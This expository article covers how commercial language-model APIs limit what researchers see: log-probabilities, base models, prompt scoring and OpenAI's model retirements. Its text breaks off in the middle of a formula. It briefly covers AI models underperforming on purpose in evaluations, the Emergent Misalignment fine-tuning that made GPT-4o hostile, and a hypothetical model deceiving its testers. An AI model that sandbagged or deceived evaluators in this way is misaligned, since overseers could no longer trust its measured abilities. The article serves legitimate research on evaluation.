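# Restrictions on what commercial language model APIs show researchers

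## What a language model API can return, and what researchers use it for

An application programming interface (API) for a language model lets a program send text to a company's model and receive the model's output. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic sell access to their models this way. The weights, the numbers set in training that determine what the model computes, stay on the company's servers, and the caller sees only what the company chooses to send back. An API returns at least the finished text, and it can also return some of what the model computes while producing that text. Most customers have no use for this extra output, but researchers who study the model itself often do.

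### From logits to text

A language model reads and produces tokens, which are words or parts of words. Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, give the example of "computation", which a model might handle as "com", "put" and "ation". Each model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, about 100,000 of them in the case of GPT-4 according to Carlini, Paleka and colleagues (2024), in *Stealing Part of a Production Language Model*. Given the text so far, the model computes one raw score for every token in the vocabulary. This score is the token's logit. A logit can be any number, negative ones included, so the softmax function has to turn the logits into probabilities:

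pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / (exp(z₁) + exp(z₂) + … + exp(zₙ))

Here zᵢ is the logit of token i and n is the size of the vocabulary. The exponential makes every score positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. The software that runs the model then samples a token, meaning it draws one at random according to these probabilities. It adds the token to the end of the text and runs the model again on the longer text, so a reply of 500 tokens takes 500 runs.

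Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens and the text so far is "The capital of Australia is". The model gives "Canberra" a logit of 3, "Sydney" 2 and "Melbourne" 0. The exponentials of these logits are 20.09, 7.39 and 1, which add up to 28.47. Dividing each exponential by that total gives the probabilities.

| Token | Logit | Probability | Log-probability | Probability after a bias of +2 on "Melbourne" |
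|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | 3 | 0.705 | -0.35 | 0.576 |
| Sydney | 2 | 0.259 | -1.35 | 0.212 |
| Melbourne | 0 | 0.035 | -3.35 | 0.212 |

A token's log-probability, which APIs call a "logprob", is the natural logarithm of its probability. It is never above zero, and it is closer to zero for likelier tokens. The probability of a longer text is the product of its tokens' probabilities, and a product of hundreds of small numbers can quickly become too small for a computer to represent. Adding log-probabilities avoids this problem. Log-probabilities also preserve the differences between logits, so "Canberra" and "Sydney" differ by 1 in both their logits and their log-probabilities. Only the logits' overall level is lost, because adding 5 to all three would leave every probability unchanged.

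An API that reports log-probabilities usually reports them for only the K most likely tokens at each position, rather than for the whole vocabulary. These are called top-K log-probabilities. OpenAI's chat completion interface lets the caller request up to 20, according to its reference page, *Create chat completion*. An API can also compute log-probabilities for text that the caller supplies, which is called prompt scoring.

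Logit bias is a number that the caller adds to the logit of a chosen token before the softmax, so it changes what the model is likely to write. A bias of +2 on "Melbourne" makes the logits 3, 2 and 2, and raises its probability from 0.035 to 0.212. The probabilities of the other two tokens fall in proportion, so "Canberra" stays about 2.7 times as likely as "Sydney". OpenAI allows values from -100 to 100, where -100 should ban the token and 100 should make the model select only that token. With a bias of -100 on "Canberra" alone, "Sydney" would come up about 88% of the time.

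Temperature, a related setting, is the number by which the software divides all the logits before the softmax. Values above 1 bring the probabilities closer together, and values below 1 move them further apart. At 0, the software always takes the token with the highest logit.

### Base models, post-training and reasoning traces

All of this holds for any language model, but what a model writes depends heavily on its training. Developers first train a model to predict the next token across a huge collection of text. This stage is called pretraining, and it produces a base model, which continues text but has not been trained to follow instructions or hold a conversation.

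OpenAI's *Aligning language models to follow instructions* (2022), which introduced InstructGPT, a version of GPT-3 with further training on human feedback, illustrates the difference with the prompt "Explain the moon landing to a 6 year old in a few sentences." GPT-3 continued with similar requests, such as to explain the theory of gravity to a 6 year old or to explain the big bang. InstructGPT answered that people went to the moon and took pictures of what they saw. Jan Leike, who led alignment research at OpenAI at the time, told Axios in *An AI to follow instructions* (2022) that GPT-3 tries to guess the pattern as if the prompt were text on a random web page. A line like that may well come from a list of exercises.

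Post-training follows pretraining and turns a base model into an assistant, usually in several stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example dialogues. Developers then optimise it for answers that people or other AI systems rate higher, or that pass a program's checks. OpenAI said that training InstructGPT this way took less than 2% of the computation and data used in pretraining, and suggested that it mostly "unlocks" abilities that GPT-3 already had but that were hard to bring out with prompts alone.

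Post-training can also produce a reasoning model, which writes out intermediate steps, called the reasoning trace or chain of thought, before its final answer. *Olmo 3* (2025) describes a base model from which the developers made a reasoning model, Olmo 3 Think, and they published the intermediate checkpoints. The blog post *What Is Reasoning* uses gpt-oss, a family of models whose weights OpenAI has published, to explain that the trace consists of ordinary tokens that the model samples one after another. The model first produces a marker that opens the reasoning part, and a parser sends the text that follows into a separate stream until another marker opens the final answer. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read both the trace and the answer. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes the raw trace as meant for analysis and safety research.

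### What the final text leaves out

The final text is one of many the model could have produced. If the model in the example writes "Canberra", the text does not show how likely "Sydney" was. Log-probabilities show how likely the model was to write other tokens, so a researcher can see how likely a wrong answer was, or detect a small shift between two versions of a model before any of their answers change. Studies of calibration, the match between how confident a model is and how often it is right, also rely on log-probabilities.

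Logit bias lets a researcher restrict a model to "yes" and "no" when it would otherwise open with a polite sentence, or rule out its most likely answer to see which answer it gives instead.

A base model lets a researcher separate what pretraining produced from what post-training added. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, compared six base models with their post-trained versions, all with public weights. One task was to judge whether a German text came from a human or an AI, and some prompts stated how common AI texts were. Hearing that AI texts are common should move a rational judge towards "AI" by a definite amount. Measured in log-odds (the difference between the log-probabilities of the two answers), base models moved too little and most post-trained models moved too much. Post-training also made the models worse on average at telling the texts apart, but it improved judgments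 about the truth of negated statements, which several base models had handled badly. Researchers therefore need the base model, because they cannot assume that post-training shifts results in one direction and correct for it.

To isolate the effect of post-training, researchers also need a base model that differs from the post-trained model only in that training. Bucknall and Trager cite a team that declined to compare InstructGPT with GPT-3 because it could not establish that instruction training was the only difference between them. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026) avoids this problem by using 13 checkpoints from the Olmo 3 family, including their shared base model. Six of the 13 went from the base model to reinforcement learning, skipping the stages in between, so a researcher can ask whether post-training caused a change and which stage was responsible.

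Reasoning traces show steps leading to a model's answer. A wrong answer alone doesn't reveal whether the model lacked the ability or wrote in its trace that it would hold back. *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues, 2026) lists among the main uses of traces helping evaluators distinguish a refusal or apparent underperformance from a real limit of the model. This use depends on the trace being accurate, and the steps it shows may not be the ones that produced the answer.

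### What it costs to sample instead

A researcher without log-probabilities can still estimate a token's probability by sending the same prompt many times and counting how often the token appears. For the three cities, a few hundred calls would give a decent estimate of the 0.705 probability. Estimating the probability of a rare token is more expensive because it takes many more calls.

A token with a probability of 0.001 has a 37% chance of never appearing in a thousand calls. The standard error of a proportion is √(p(1−p)/m), where p is the probability and m the number of calls. At a thousand calls that is also about 0.001, as large as the probability itself. Reducing the error to a tenth of the probability takes about 100,000 calls. To detect that an update doubled the probability from 0.001 to 0.002, a researcher needs roughly 12,000 calls to each version before the difference reaches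 twice its standard error. If the token is among those the API lists, a single call gives the probability for one version, as a log-probability of -6.91.

Probabilities this small are common. If each token has a probability of 0.5, a specific ten-token sentence has a probability of about 0.001. Most exact sentences that a safety researcher might worry about are less likely than that.

The saving is smaller for ordinary test scores. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) splits the variance of an average score into a part from the choice of questions and a part from randomness in the model's answers. In the paper's example, the model's chance of a correct answer is spread evenly between 0 and 1 across the questions, and this randomness accounts for two thirds of the total variance. Asking every question twice removes a third of the total, asking four times removes half, and asking six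 times removes five ninths. Reading the probability of the correct token removes the full two thirds with one call per question.

Miller advises against setting the temperature to 0 to remove this luck. At temperature 0, each question counts as wholly right or wholly wrong, and in a true/false version of the example the variance between questions triples, from 1/12 to 1/4. The total variance is the same as before, but asking each question again no longer reduces it.

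Miller's shortcut works when the answer is the first thing the model writes. When a model reasons first, the probability of its answer depends on the reasoning trace it happened to produce. Log-probabilities at the last step then describe only one of very many possible traces, so Miller recommends repeated sampling in such cases. As models get better at reasoning before they answer, a single log-probability therefore reveals less about how likely an answer is across all traces. For measuring the probability of a particular token within a trace, using log-probabilities still takes less compute than repeated sampling.

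Plenty of research needs only a model's inputs and outputs. Some of the 12 researchers whom Bucknall and Trager interviewed thought there was still a lot to learn from these alone. A doctoral student who designed evaluations partly agreed but complained that this work gets "pretty expensive" when one wants statistically significant results.

### Three levels of access

The most limited API access returns only the final text. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) borrows the term "black-box" from software security for this kind of access, where users design inputs and analyse the outputs.

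The other extreme is access to the weights, which lets researchers compute the logits of every token at every position in any text and examine the model's internal states. Laubrock, for example, took the internal states of one checkpoint and put them into another to find out where in the network an answer had changed. This is usually called "white-box" access, and it includes further training of the model. Anyone with enough hardware can have it with an open-weight model, but that helps only if the open model shows the behaviour being studied. In 2023, seven of Bucknall and Trager's 12 interviewees brought up abilities that appear only in the largest models, and one of them compared GPT-4 with an open model of 20 billion parameters. That gap was specific to the time, but even without it, a study of a substitute does not establish whether the commercial model behaves the same way.

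The middle level, "grey-box" access, provides text with partial internal outputs. It includes log-probabilities and logit bias. Reasoning traces are harder to classify. Charnock and colleagues list them under black-box access, which makes sense if the levels separate what a model writes from what it computes. For someone calling an API, it is more useful to separate the final answer from anything beyond it, which puts traces in the middle level with log-probabilities. A base model falls outside this scale because it is a different model rather than another output of the same one, and a company can offer its text with or without log-probabilities.

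## The retirement of OpenAI's base models, 2023 to 2026

OpenAI offered base models through its API for a little over six years. In June 2020 it introduced the Completions API, which took any text as a prompt and returned a continuation. Its base models were four sizes of GPT-3, called ada, babbage, curie and davinci from smallest to largest. To get a translation, a user wrote the beginning of a document in which a translation would naturally come next. OpenAI withdrew its base models in stages between 2023 and 2026, and never put the base version of GPT-4 on general sale.

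### Codex and its three days' notice

OpenAI first retired Codex, a family of models it had trained on program code and offered as a "free limited beta" since 2021 (*Opening up ChatGPT*, 2023). It announced the shutdown on 20 March 2023 and shut the models down on 23 March, according to *Deprecations*, its running record of retired models.

The Codex model code-davinci-002 could continue ordinary prose as well as code, and OpenAI's record lists it among the base GPT models. A pseudonymous researcher called janus describes it as "the GPT-3.5 base model" in *Impressions from base-GPT-4*, a discussion on the forum LessWrong. OpenAI built the later InstructGPT models, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003, on top of it. Researchers needed code-davinci-002 to isolate the effect of instruction training on those two models, because the original davinci also differed from them in its pretraining.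 text-davinci-003 stayed on the API until January 2024, nine months after most users lost access to code-davinci-002.

Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, computer scientists at Princeton University, objected the same week in *OpenAI’s policies hinder reproducible research on language models*, on AI Snake Oil. Small changes in a model can considerably change an experiment's outcome. If a reader repeats a Codex study on GPT-3.5 and gets a different answer, the reader can't tell whether the paper was wrong or the new model behaves differently. Kapoor and Narayanan spoke of hundreds of affected papers, though their search for computer science preprints with "Codex" in the abstract found 96. They thought this was an undercount because it left out papers published elsewhere. But a paper can mention Codex in its abstract without having used the API, so 96 is only a rough estimate.

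OpenAI responded by letting researchers apply for continued access. Kapoor and Narayanan were not satisfied because OpenAI had not explained who counted as a researcher or how long applicants would wait, and had promised access only "for a limited period of time". OpenAI's record lists code-davinci-002 a second time with a shutdown date of 4 January 2024, which probably marks the end of this arrangement. Microsoft, which sells OpenAI's models through its Azure cloud service, lists the model's retirement date there as 14 June 2024. So some people could still rerun a Codex experiment more than a year after the withdrawal, but they needed OpenAI's approval or an existing Azure deployment.

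OpenAI has since lengthened its notice periods. It now promises at least six months' notice for generally available models. In 2023, Kapoor and Narayanan complained that it kept fixed versions of its newer models for only three months. Longer notice gives researchers time to finish a study, but it doesn't help readers who want to check that study two years later.

### From completion to chat

OpenAI announced its most far-reaching decision on 6 July 2023. It said it would retire its older completion models in six months, label the Completions API "legacy", and focus on the Chat Completions API, which takes a list of messages instead of a single text. It also said it had no plans to release new public models through the Completions API.

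OpenAI gave mostly commercial reasons for the retirement. Chat Completions was four months old and already accounted for 97% of GPT usage on the API. OpenAI said that structured prompts often gave better results and that it wanted to make better use of its computing capacity. Its one security reason was that separating the customer's instructions from text from elsewhere lowers the risk of prompt injection, in which an attacker hides commands in that text. The announcement did not mention competitors copying the models or any danger in base models themselves.

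These reasons are plausible, and a company has little incentive to maintain an interface for 3% of its traffic. But the 97% figure measures customers' requests, and research can be a tiny share of requests while depending entirely on the old interface. The decision was about formats, and OpenAI did not present it as one about base models. It still ended the supply of new base models, because they were available only through the old format.

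On 4 January 2024, OpenAI replaced ada and babbage with babbage-002, and curie and davinci with davinci-002. The price of the largest base model fell from $20 to $2 per million tokens. OpenAI automatically redirected the four old names to the new models, so an old script that requested "davinci" would run without an error but return results from a different model. Customers who had fine-tuned the old models, or trained them further on their own examples, lost those versions and had to train new ones.

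The two replacements lasted less than three years. OpenAI stopped new fine-tuning on them on 28 October 2024, after two months' notice. On 26 September 2025 it announced that it would shut them down on 28 September 2026, along with other older models whose usage was declining. It recommended GPT-5.4 mini and GPT-5 mini instead. Both are assistants, so they suited customers who needed cheap text but not researchers who needed a base model. OpenAI later scheduled GPT-5 mini for shutdown too, on 11 December 2026, about eleven weeks after the base models.

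OpenAI appears to have shut down both models as planned on 28 September 2026. Digital Matters' *OpenAI Shuts Off Seventeen Models on October 23* (2026) reported that date in early October, and endoflife.date's *OpenAI API models*, an independent tracker, gives the same one. Either could have copied it from OpenAI's schedule, but by November OpenAI had also removed both models from its list of upcoming shutdowns. Azure had retired them much earlier, on 27 January 2025, according to Microsoft's list of retired models. OpenAI scheduled the shutdown of customers' fine-tuned versions for 23 October 2026.

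By then the models were of limited use for studying current systems. OpenAI's product page for *davinci-002* lists the model's intelligence as low and its knowledge cutoff as September 2021. Most of the loss to research had happened in 2023, when OpenAI's public base models were no longer from the same generation as its best models.

### Who could use the GPT-4 base model

OpenAI released GPT-4 on 14 March 2023, a week before it withdrew Codex, and sold only the post-trained version. A few people outside the company used the base version. The best-documented case is *Capabilities of GPT-4 on Medical Challenge Problems* (2023), written by employees of OpenAI and of Microsoft, its largest investor. They wrote that they had "gained access" to the base model, which they called GPT-4-base, to study the effect of post-training.

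For people without such ties, the evidence is informal. The person who opened the LessWrong discussion had heard that OpenAI gave access "very selectively for research purposes" and had never seen a public discussion of what the model was like. janus had used it but was still waiting for OpenAI's permission to share its outputs, and put "[redacted]" where an example should have been. Readers with access to neither the model nor its outputs have to take janus's descriptions on trust.

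janus generated four 100-token continuations at a time, chose one, and continued from there. GPT-4-base seemed far more capable than code-davinci-002 on technical subjects, and much more sensitive to the prompt. If the text so far contained incoherent passages, the older models tended to carry on regardless, while GPT-4-base sometimes produced complaints about the gibberish and ended the document. This is weak evidence about how good the model was, because picking the best of four continuations makes any model look better and janus did no counting. But it does suggest that a researcher who writes a careless prompt could easily conclude that a base model lacks an ability that a better prompt would have brought out.

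OpenAI also runs a Researcher Access Program, which offers API credits and reopened for applications in February 2025. OpenAI is particularly interested in researchers who have little funding. The credits don't by themselves give access to models that OpenAI has kept off the API.

### Comparing a model before and after post-training

When a chat model fails at a task, researchers can't tell from its failures alone whether its developers trained the ability away or the model never had it. If the base model succeeds, the first explanation becomes much more likely. Researchers can also check the base model for unwanted behaviour, such as a tendency to agree with whatever the user believes. If the base model already shows the tendency, post-training can't be its only source.

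For the *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), OpenAI gave the multiple-choice parts of a set of exams to GPT-4 before and after reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the stage of post-training that uses people's ratings. The base model averaged 73.7% and the RLHF model 74.0%. OpenAI concluded that post-training "does not substantially alter base model capability". Scores on some individual exams changed much more than the average did.

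| Exam (multiple-choice part) | Base model | After RLHF | Change in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| US chemistry olympiad, local exam 2022 | 51.7% | 63.3% | +11.6 |
| GRE Quantitative | 57.5% | 67.5% | +10.0 |
| LSAT | 67.0% | 72.0% | +5.0 |
| SAT Math | 91.4% | 86.2% | -5.2 |
| AP Art History | 72.5% | 66.2% | -6.3 |
| SAT Writing | 90.9% | 84.1% | -6.8 |

The changes follow no obvious pattern by subject. The GRE and the SAT both test mathematics, but their scores moved in opposite directions. The exams are also short. The largest change in the table, 11.6 points on the 60-question chemistry exam, amounts to seven questions. Treating the two scores as independent samples gives a standard error of about nine points for the difference, so chance could easily produce a change that large. The average across all the exams is more reliable than any single row, but an average change near zero doesn't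 rule out real gains in some subjects and losses in others.

The medical study found what looks like one of those losses. It tested both versions of GPT-4 on 14 datasets of medical questions, once with the question alone and once with five worked examples in the prompt. The base model did 3 to 5% better. The study suggested that OpenAI might be able to refine its fine-tuning to make the model safe with less loss of accuracy. The result doesn't contradict OpenAI's, because a small loss in one subject can easily disappear in an average over many. But a hospital choosing a model could not have relied on OpenAI's average, and only the small group with access to the base model could have discovered the difference.

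Both studies relied on multiple-choice questions. OpenAI warned that free-response answers were hard to compare fairly because its method of collecting them probably favoured a model that follows instructions. Multiple choice avoids this problem because researchers can check which answer letter the model assigns the highest probability. But post-training probably changes long free text the most, which is also the hardest output to compare. A score can also hide a change in the model's confidence. For example, post-training made GPT-4's calibration worse.

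Other researchers wanted a base model so they could control what it had learned. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) asked whether a model that learns "A is B" also learns "B is A". This is hard to test with real facts because nobody outside the company knows the order in which the training data presented them. The researchers therefore invented people, wrote short descriptions of each, and used OpenAI's fine-tuning service to train GPT-3 base models on sentences that linked each name to its description.

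When the training sentences gave the description before the name, the largest GPT-3, with 175 billion parameters, supplied the right name for 96.7% of new prompts in the same order. When the prompt gave the name and asked for the description, it was right 0.1% of the time. The researchers also checked log-probabilities to see whether the model favored the correct answer even when it didn't output it. When the training sentences had given the name first, prompting with the description made the correct name no more likely than a random one, so sampling more answers would not have recovered it.

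The researchers saw the same failure in a 7-billion-parameter version of Meta's open-weight Llama, so the finding doesn't rest on OpenAI's models alone. The API let the researchers run the same test at four sizes, up to a model that few universities could have trained themselves, and the failure did not go away as the models grew. The paper appeared in September 2023. On 4 January 2024 OpenAI switched off every model that customers had fine-tuned from the original GPT-3, so anyone who wants to check the result now has to use other models.

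### Do open-weight base models fill the gap?

In 2023 Kapoor and Narayanan proposed that researchers instead use open models such as BLOOM, which an international group of researchers had published the year before. Open models have improved a great deal since then. By the end of 2025 a researcher could download base versions of Meta's Llama 3.1 in sizes up to 405 billion parameters, of Alibaba's Qwen 2.5, of DeepSeek-V3 and of Olmo 3, whose developers also published its training data. A downloaded model stays the same for as long as someone keeps the file. The researcher can also see every logit, which was never possible with OpenAI's base models. OpenAI's gpt-oss models can't replace those base models because the company published only the post-trained versions.

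These open models are better than davinci-002 was for studying general questions about post-training. Laubrock's experiments and the Olmo 3 study of output diversity both depended on knowing exactly which model came from which, and OpenAI often left that unclear. Open models have also let researchers ask what reinforcement learning adds to a reasoning model.

Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs Beyond the Base Model?*, compared base models from the Qwen 2.5 and Llama 3.1 families with versions trained with reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. They measured "pass@k", which counts a problem as solved if at least one of k attempts is correct. The trained models did better with a single attempt, but as k grew into the tens and hundreds, the base models caught up and then solved more problems.

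A made-up example shows how both can be true. Suppose the base model solves one problem in 20% of attempts and a second in 2%, while the trained model solves the first in 90% and the second never. On a single attempt, the trained model averages 45% and the base model 11%. The chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ, where p is the chance of success on one attempt. With 256 attempts, the base model has a more than 99% chance of solving each problem, while the trained model still solves only the first. Yue and colleagues concluded that reinforcement learning had mostly made the models more likely to produce solutions they could already reach, while narrowing the range of problems they could solve at all.

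Liu, Diao and colleagues (2025), in *ProRL*, trained a small model for much longer and got a different result. Their trained model solved some problems that the base model failed no matter how many attempts it had. The two papers' results may differ because of how much reinforcement learning the models received and on what kinds of problems. If so, neither result can be applied to OpenAI's reasoning models, because outsiders don't know how much reinforcement learning those models received or on what problems. The direct test would be to run the same comparison on a commercial reasoning model and its own base model, which requires access to the base model.

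Another difficulty with the substitutes is that "base model" has become a less exact description. Developers now often include instructions, questions with answers, and worked reasoning in the last part of pretraining, as Olmo 3's developers did, so a base model may act somewhat like an assistant before post-training begins. Researchers can search Olmo 3's training data to see where a behavior came from, but the data for most other open-weight models remain private.

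The other difficulty is cost. Running a large open model takes several expensive processors, and training it takes far more. A commenter on *Impressions from base-GPT-4* estimated that full fine-tuning of the 405-billion-parameter Llama needs roughly 100 of Nvidia's H100 processors, to hold 16 bytes per parameter, or about 6.5 terabytes, plus working memory. A researcher who used to pay OpenAI by the token can rent a hosted copy or choose a smaller model, but the behaviour of interest may not appear at the smaller size.

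The open models largely resolve the complaint about reproducibility, and most research on the general effects of post-training now uses them. But if a future GPT model is found to deceive its testers, researchers will not be able to tell from an Olmo base model's good behavior whether OpenAI's pretraining or its post-training was responsible.

### The end of self-serve fine-tuning

OpenAI is also closing its fine-tuning service, through which API customers could upload examples and get back a privately trained version of a model. On 7 May 2026 it stopped accepting training jobs from organisations that had never run one. On 2 July it excluded those that had not used a fine-tuned model in the previous 60 days, and on 6 January 2027 it will end new training jobs for everyone else. Existing fine-tuned models will keep running until OpenAI retires the models they are built on, which for most will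 be soon. In *Deprecation notice*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer listed the chat models that would outlast the shutdowns announced by July 2026 and marked four as open to fine-tuning: GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and their "mini" versions. OpenAI has since scheduled all four, with their fine-tuned versions, for shutdown on 14 January 2027, so a model trained on the last permitted day will run for about a week.

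The service always had limits as a research tool. In the LessWrong discussion, the pseudonymous writer gwern argued that OpenAI trained only a small add-on to the model and hid some of the settings from customers. If so, failing to teach GPT-4o something through the API proves very little about what it can learn. A positive result is much safer, because the behaviour did appear. Betley, Tan and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Misalignment*, obtained one by fine-tuning GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant writes insecure code without telling the user. Afterwards the model gave harmful or hostile answers to about 20% of a selected set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would wish for or what it thought about humans and AI. The original GPT-4o gave none. The effect disappeared when the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such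 as a computer security class, so the code alone was not the cause. The researchers found a weaker effect in several open-weight models, so a team with only those models would have underestimated it.

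## Scoring a supplied text: what OpenAI removed in 2023

OpenAI's completion models could continue a text and also return the probability of a text the caller had written. Researchers used this second function, called prompt scoring, to check whether a model's training data contained benchmarks or copyrighted books, and to study what the model had learned about grammar. OpenAI removed prompt scoring from its newest completion model in October 2023 and did not add it to the chat models.

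### What the API returned

The Completions API had an "echo" setting that returned the caller's prompt along with the new text, according to *text completion*, LiteLLM's guide to the same settings. A caller who also switched on "logprobs" received the log-probability of each prompt token, given the tokens before it. A model can compute these in a single pass over the text, so scoring a thousand tokens took one call and no sampling.

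The log-probability of the whole text is the sum over its tokens:

log P(x) = log p(x₁) + log p(x₂ | x₁) + … + log p(x_N | x₁, …, x_N₋₁)

Longer texts have lower totals, so researchers divide the total by the number of tokens N to compare texts of different lengths. Perplexity converts that average back from logarithms:

perplexity = exp(−log P(x) / N)

Suppose a model assigns probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1 to the three tokens of a text. Their log-probabilities are -0.69, -1.39 and -2.30, which add up to about -4.38. The average is -1.46, and the perplexity is exp(1.46), or about 4.3. On average, the model was as uncertain as if it were choosing among 4.3 equally likely tokens at each step. A text that it predicted with complete certainty would have a perplexity of 1.

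### How OpenAI removed it

The chat models came to the API in March 2023 without log-probabilities, so Hu and Levy (2023) left ChatGPT and GPT-4 out of their experiments in *Prompting is not a substitute for probability measurements in large language models*. When OpenAI announced in July that it would retire its older completion models, it said it was working to close the chat interface's remaining gaps, including the lack of log probabilities "for completion tokens", the tokens the model writes. It did not mention log-probabilities for the prompt.

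In September OpenAI released gpt-3.5-turbo-instruct to replace text-davinci-003. The new model supported log-probabilities at first, as Durner noted in his blog post *OpenAI's GPT 3.5 Instruct Model Announcement*. In October OpenAI stopped allowing "echo" and "logprobs" together on this model. Hu and Levy, who had relied on log-probability measurements, wrote that this happened two days before a conference accepted their paper. Developers reported that the base models babbage-002 and davinci-002 still allowed the combination. OpenAI has since retired both models.

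Late in 2023 OpenAI added log-probabilities to the chat models, for generated tokens only.

OpenAI does not appear to have given a public reason for the October change. The reasons it gave in July were about retiring old models, but in October it removed a function from a model that was a few weeks old and that it continued to sell. OpenAI may have had a legal motive, since prompt scoring helps outsiders look for copyrighted text in the training data, but this is a guess. The attack that Carlini and colleagues published in 2024 is an unlikely explanation, because it used log-probabilities of generated tokens, which OpenAI was about to make more widely available.

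### Why log-probabilities of generated tokens are no replacement

A researcher who wants to score "The keys to the cabinet are" needs the probability of "are" whether or not the model would have written it. With a completion model, the researcher can get this slowly, one token at a time. The researcher sends the first token, asks for one new token, looks up the second token of the text in the top-K list, and repeats this to the end. A text of 1,000 tokens takes about 1,000 calls, and because each call resends the text so far, the input adds up to about 500,000 tokens.

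The result would still have gaps, because when the text's next token is missing from the list, the researcher learns only that it is no more likely than the last token listed. These missing tokens affect the total log probability most, since a single token with a probability of 0.0001 lowers it by 9.2, about as much as 13 tokens with a probability of 0.5.

Chat models add a further problem because the interface presents the researcher's text as a user's message, so the next token is the start of a reply. Given "The keys to the cabinet", a chat model may well begin by asking what the user wants to know about the keys. Its log-probabilities then measure how likely an assistant's reply to the fragment is, rather than the probability of the sentence.

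### Asking the model for a judgement

A researcher who cannot measure the probability a model assigns to a sentence can ask the model about the sentence instead. Hu and Levy tested how well this works on three sizes of Flan-T5, an open-weight model from Google, and three of OpenAI's completion models: text-curie-001, text-davinci-002 and text-davinci-003.

To measure knowledge of grammar directly, they compared the probability of "Every child has studied" with that of "Every child have studied". The two sentences differ in one word, so sentence length and topic can't explain a difference in probability. In the prompted version, they asked the model whether each sentence was a good sentence of English and compared the probabilities of the answers "Yes" and "No". In a variant, they gave the model both sentences and had it pick one. They also had the models predict the last word of a sentence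 and choose the more plausible ending, such as "arrow" over "interview" after "The archer released the". Each task had three prompts.

Direct measurement nearly always gave the best results. Exceptions included the smallest Flan-T5, which predicted last words best when given an instruction. Prompted grammar judgements improved when the model saw both sentences at once. Prompted and direct results agreed less as the question moved further from next-word prediction.

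Hu and Levy concluded that a model may have learned a rule even if it fails a prompted test of it. This matters for published claims about what models lack. Dentella and colleagues, for example, had asked GPT-3 to judge rare constructions and inferred from its answers that it had "a critical lack of understanding" even of common words.

The evidence covers only six models, none of them a chat model, and only prompts without worked examples. The result reversed in a small Mandarin test, where text-davinci-003 chose the right sentence in 60% of pairs by direct measurement and 80% when prompted. Hu and Levy suggested that a model optimised for English may need some Chinese context before it can score a Chinese sentence well. Current assistants may also be much better than these models at answering questions about sentences, but checking this on a commercial model requires the direct measurement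 for comparison.

Hu and Levy's prompted tests also used log-probabilities, for answers such as "Yes" and "No". So when OpenAI added log-probabilities to its chat models, researchers could use this weaker method on them, but not Hu and Levy's stronger one.

### Testing for leaked benchmarks

If a benchmark's questions are in a model's training data, the model may recall the answers, and its score then overstates its ability. Outsiders usually can't inspect the training data of a commercial model. *Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) presents a test for such contamination that needs only the log-probabilities of supplied text.

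The test relies on the order of the questions. In most benchmarks this order is arbitrary, so a model that has never seen the file has no reason to favour the published order over any other. A model that has trained on the file may have memorised which question follows which. The test has four steps:

1. Split the benchmark into blocks of neighbouring questions. With 1,000 questions and 50 blocks, each block has 20.
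2. Score each block in its published order.
3. Shuffle the questions within the block, score it again, and repeat this about 50 times.
4. Subtract the average shuffled score from the published-order score, and use a t-test to check whether the difference, averaged over all blocks, is larger than chance would produce.

The tester can choose the false-positive rate in advance. At a threshold of 5%, the test should flag about one clean benchmark in twenty. A simpler version ranks the published order of the whole benchmark against the shuffled orders. With 100 shuffles, its p-value can't fall below about 0.01. Matching one of the block version's p-values would have taken about 100 billion shuffles.

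To check the method, Oren and colleagues trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on Wikipedia text into which they had inserted ten benchmarks, some once and others up to 100 times. The test detected all seven benchmarks that appeared at least ten times, with p-values below 10⁻¹⁰, but missed all three that appeared once. In a second experiment with one to seven copies, detection became reliable at around four. The test would probably miss a benchmark that leaked only once, though Oren and colleagues cite earlier work in which a single copy barely changed the model's score.

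They then tested Llama 2, Mistral, Pythia and GPT-2 XL on eight benchmarks and found little sign of contamination. The lowest p-value was 0.001, for Mistral on a set of school science questions. They called this borderline, because running more tests makes it more likely that one gives a low p-value by chance.

All four models have public weights. The test would be most useful for commercial models, whose developers keep the training data private, but running it on them requires prompt scoring. The test takes about 2,600 scorings for a benchmark of 1,000 questions. If each question has 100 tokens, the token-by-token method would need more than five million calls to do this, and would still miss the unlikely tokens. *Contamination Report for Multilingual Benchmarks* (2024) also applied the test to open models.

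Even with full log-probabilities, the test detects a leak only if the model could memorise the questions in their published order. It misses questions that reached the training data in a different order or as paraphrases on scattered web pages. The test also requires the published order to be arbitrary, and Oren and colleagues suspected that it was not for at least 14 of the 57 subject tests in MMLU, a widely used exam benchmark.

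The substitute tests for commercial models use only the text a model writes. Sainz and colleagues asked GPT-3 and GPT-4 to write out examples from a named benchmark. Golchin and Surdeanu gave a model the beginning of an example, asked it to write the rest, and had GPT-4 judge how close the result was to the original. A model that reproduces a long, unusual question word for word has almost certainly seen it. But Oren and colleagues point out that these methods have no guaranteed false-positive rate and work only if the model has memorised the text strongly enough to write it out. A negative result proves little, because a model can have seen a question often enough to answer it better without being able to recite it.

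### Was this text in the training data?

Prompt scoring also allows membership tests, which assess whether a given text was in the training data. The simplest test checks whether the text has low perplexity, but this also flags text that is merely easy to predict, such as a standard legal notice.

Shi, Ajith and colleagues (2023), in *Detecting Pretraining Data from Large Language Models*, proposed looking only at the least likely tokens. Their reasoning was that an unfamiliar text usually contains a few words that surprise the model, while a text from the training data has fewer of them. The score, Min-K% Prob, is the average log-probability of the K% least likely tokens:

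Min-K%(x) = (1/E) × Σ log p(xᵢ | x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

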